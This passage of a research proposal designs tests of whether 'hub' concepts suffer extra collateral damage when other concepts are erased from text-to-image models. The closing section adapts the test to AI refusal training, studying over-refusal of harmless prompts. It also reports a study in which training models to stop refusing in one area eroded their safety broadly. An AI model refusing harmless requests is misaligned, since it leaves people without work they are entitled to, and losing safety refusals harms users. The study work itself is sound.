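
r(i) is how much damage removing target i generally does, and f is a flexible curve relating damage to similarity. N(j) is the k-occurrence of concept j, F(j) is the logarithm of its frequency in the training data, and A(j) is how well the original model drew it. S(j) is the density of its surroundings, measured by its average similarity to its nearest neighbors. The hubness explanation concerns β.

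The curve f has to be flexible because damage may rise sharply above some level of similarity. A straight line would then underestimate the damage for the closest pairs, and because hubs belong to many close pairs, that error could bias β.

But including similarity could hide a real effect of hubness. In the cutoff version of the hubness explanation, hubs are damaged because they are similar enough to many targets. Pair similarity would then account for all of the damage, and β would be zero even if hubs were damaged most. The researchers should therefore fit the equation both with and without f. The fit without f should also leave out density, which partly measures the same closeness.

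| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Hubs suffer no more than other concepts of equal frequency and original ability | Evidence against hubness |
| Hubs suffer more, but not after accounting for pair similarity | Hubs suffer because they are similar to many targets, as the cutoff version predicts |
| Hubs suffer more even at the same similarity to the target | Evidence that hubness matters beyond similarity |
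| The same concepts suffer repeatedly, but they are not hubs | Fragility or another property of the concepts |

Comparing ranks directly would help with the third result. Suppose two concepts each have a cosine of 0.6 with their own target, but one is its target's third nearest neighbor and the other is the 300th, because its target lies in a crowded region. Removing the targets should damage the first concept more if rank matters, but damage both equally if only similarity matters.

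k-occurrence also depends on the chosen vocabulary. Adding 500 dog breeds to the list would change the counts for "poodle" without changing the image generator at all. A count cannot itself cause damage, so it is useful only as a summary of the geometry. The result should hold for several vocabularies, and a β that changes sign when researchers swap one word list for another would be weak evidence.

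### Frequency, fragility and density

Concept frequency could produce a false result in either direction. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that models need exponentially more training examples of a concept for a linear gain in accuracy, so the regression uses the logarithm of frequency. This may also make rare concepts fragile. If their embeddings are vague and close to the average, they will be hubs too, and hubness will seem to cause damage that comes from rarity.

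Researchers need to measure how frequency relates to hubness in each space, because Nielsen and colleagues found a relation for hubs in next-token prediction but not for hubs among the vocabulary vectors.

Measuring original ability requires similar care. The same loss of image quality lowers accuracy more for a concept that the model already drew poorly, so researchers should convert accuracies to a scale that corrects for this. They should also use one set of images to estimate original ability and another as the baseline for measuring damage. Otherwise, a concept that scored well by luck before the removal would appear both more able and more damaged than it was.

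A sham removal would measure fragility directly. Researchers would run the whole procedure several times with a meaningless string as the target and record which concepts get worse. If "oboe" fails after a sham removal, its failure after the removal of "Van Gogh" is weak evidence about hubness.

Density is the hardest variable to separate from hubness, because hubs tend to lie in dense regions. If density and the other variables explain 80% of the variation in k-occurrence, the test needs five times as many concepts to estimate β equally well. Detecting an effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.2 would then require about 1,000 concepts instead of about 200. The test's 100,000 pairs of targets and concepts do not help much, since there are only 1,000 values of k-occurrence.

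The number of targets also matters. In a vocabulary of 5,000, a concept with a k-occurrence of 100 is among the ten nearest neighbors of 2% of other concepts. It would be a close neighbor of about two of the 100 targets, compared with 0.2 for an average concept. Two cases are too few to judge one hub, but 50 such hubs would provide about 100 cases, compared with ten for 50 average concepts.

### Raw and corrected similarity

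The analysis should be repeated with similarities corrected for hubness. If hubs cause damage because the edit acts on their raw overlap with the target, raw cosine similarity should predict the damage better than the corrected score. If the corrected score predicts it better, the hubs probably only look close to the target, and the edit does not affect them much.

This comparison can fail for an algebraic reason. CSLS doubles the cosine and subtracts one amount for each of the two concepts. The regression already has a separate term for each target, and its density term can be the same as the amount subtracted for the other concept. If it is, and f is linear, replacing cosine with CSLS changes only the weights and leaves the fit exactly the same. The two scores therefore need to be compared without those terms. Subtracting the mean embedding before calculating the cosine avoids this problem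 because it changes the similarities in a way the other terms cannot reproduce.

The analysis should also cover the text encoder and the layers that the edit changes. If hubness is the cause, k-occurrence among the edited keys or values should predict damage better than k-occurrence in the text encoder. The researchers should choose one main measure in advance, because testing keys and values in 16 layers would produce 32 results, and one or two would look significant by chance.

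### Changing hubness directly

Even a careful regression could miss some other difference between hubs and ordinary concepts. In their study of entanglement, Wybitul and colleagues avoided part of this problem by changing the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed. They first confirmed with three measures that their training had separated biology from other subjects. The training also separated some subjects that should have stayed together, but only a quarter to a third as much.

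A similar experiment could adjust a text encoder so that chosen concepts have slightly more or less of the direction that all embeddings share. In the earlier example with 10,000 concepts, a small increase was enough to turn an ordinary concept into a hub. Researchers would remove the same targets before and after the adjustment and compare the damage to each chosen concept. The concept's frequency would stay the same, but they would have to check that the adjustment hadn't changed how well the model drew it. A large increase in damage would be strong evidence that hubness matters in practice, while a small one would suggest that damage follows similarity smoothly.

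### Judging the images without CLIP

A test could find a link between similarity and damage because CLIP measures both. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, for example, CLIP assigns each image whichever of 65 labels has the highest cosine similarity with it, so similar labels are easier to confuse. Suppose an image's correct label scores 0.01 higher than a similar label and 0.08 higher than an unrelated one, and an edit changes these margins at random with a standard deviation of 0.02. The similar label then outscores the correct one in 31% of cases, and the unrelated label does so in 0.003%. Concepts with similar labels would appear far more damaged even if every image had deteriorated equally.

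Labeling images with CLIP could also hide damage to hubs. If a label is close to most images in CLIP's embedding space, CLIP may still assign the correct label to a poor image of that concept, which would make the concept look better preserved than it is.

A classifier trained separately on labeled images does not share CLIP's geometry. *UnlearnCanvas* (2024) provides such a classifier for 60 artistic styles and 20 objects, which recognized the style of 98% of images from a generator trained on the same data. But separate classifiers can also overuse certain labels. After ESD removed an object, the classifier often labeled the resulting images "sea" or "trees", because they contained wavy or leafy textures and no clear object. This also made "sea" itself seem poorly erased. Any model used to judge the images should therefore have a "none of these" option, and people should check a sample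 of its decisions.

### Damage matrices that already exist

Some published results could provide an easier first test. *UnlearnCanvas* includes heatmaps for nine removal methods, showing how removing each style or object affects the others. With 80 concepts, researchers could detect a correlation of about 0.31 between k-occurrence and vulnerability.

When developers removed an object, eight of the nine methods harmed styles more than they harmed other objects, which is hard to explain by similarity. Under EDiff, accuracy was 94% for the other objects and 48% for styles. Styles may be more fragile, or the result may depend on the prompts, each of which names both a style and an object. The heatmaps would show whether the same few styles failed after every removal.

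The matrix from Jin and Ren covers far more texts and would give a better estimate of how skewed vulnerability is, but it measures forgetting while a model learns new tasks. Su and colleagues have a 100 × 100 matrix for each model and algorithm. Each column represents a set of passages, so a reanalysis could test whether some sets are hubs but not whether single passages are.

EraseBench is less suitable, although its supplement gives results for individual concepts. Amara and colleagues mostly tested each removed concept against concepts related to it, so few concepts have scores under many different removals.

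### Cost

Generating the images would probably take longest. With ten images per concept after each removal, the full test needs one million images, or about 280 hours on one graphics processor at one second per image. Ten images give a rough score for a single pair, but each concept would have 1,000 images across all the removals.

The time needed for the removals depends heavily on the method. At the running times reported in *UnlearnCanvas*, 100 removals would take about 12 hours with UCE, 171 with ESD and 825 with SPM. Counting neighbors among 5,000 concepts requires 12.5 million comparisons, which a computer can do in seconds. For collections of millions of prompts, *On Finding Hubs in High Dimensions with Sampling* describes a way to find hubs from samples without making every comparison.

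Language models also take a lot of storage. The 100 unlearned copies of Llama that one algorithm produced took up about 1.5 terabytes, though researchers could delete each copy after measuring it.

### The same test for refusals

The test could be adapted to refusal training by replacing targets with categories of harm, and kept concepts with harmless prompts. For each category, such as counterfeiting, researchers would train a fresh copy of a model to refuse requests in that category. They would then measure how much more often it refuses each harmless prompt than a copy trained only on ordinary examples. OR-Bench has enough harmless prompts, but its ten categories are too few. It would be better to use fifty or more narrow categories, each with the same number of harmful examples and the same refusal wording.

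A harmless prompt's k-occurrence would again be the number of harmful prompts that have it among their nearest harmless neighbors. The count should exclude harmful prompts from the category used in training, so that it measures closeness to other kinds of harm. If hubness matters, training on almost any category should make the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts with high counts.

The regression would need two measures of similarity, one to the closest harmful training prompt and one to the average of all the harmful training prompts. It would also need a measure of cues, such as how much more often a prompt's words appear in refused examples than in answered ones. A strong trigger word can create a hub, so researchers should repeat the training with the same prompts but attach the fixed refusal statement to different ones, as Kim and Kim did.

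The embeddings should come from the model before refusal training, preferably a model that refuses little, because refusal can make the embeddings of different prompts more similar in the later layers.

Researchers should record both the refusal rate and the difference in log-probability between a refusal and a helpful answer, which changes smoothly. If hubs score only slightly higher than other concepts on the second measure but are refused much more often, a threshold is turning a small difference in similarity into a large difference in behavior, as the hubness explanation requires.

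*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a related experiment in the opposite direction, in which models were trained to stop refusing in one area at a time. The study compared the areas' main directions inside the model, after subtracting an average, to see whether overlap could predict how the effects spread. The spread was uneven. Changes to cybersecurity refusals had an especially strong effect on safety, and changes to safety refusals affected nearly every other area. Changing some areas may therefore do more harm than changing others, whichever prompts researchers test, so the refusal version also needs a separate term for each area.
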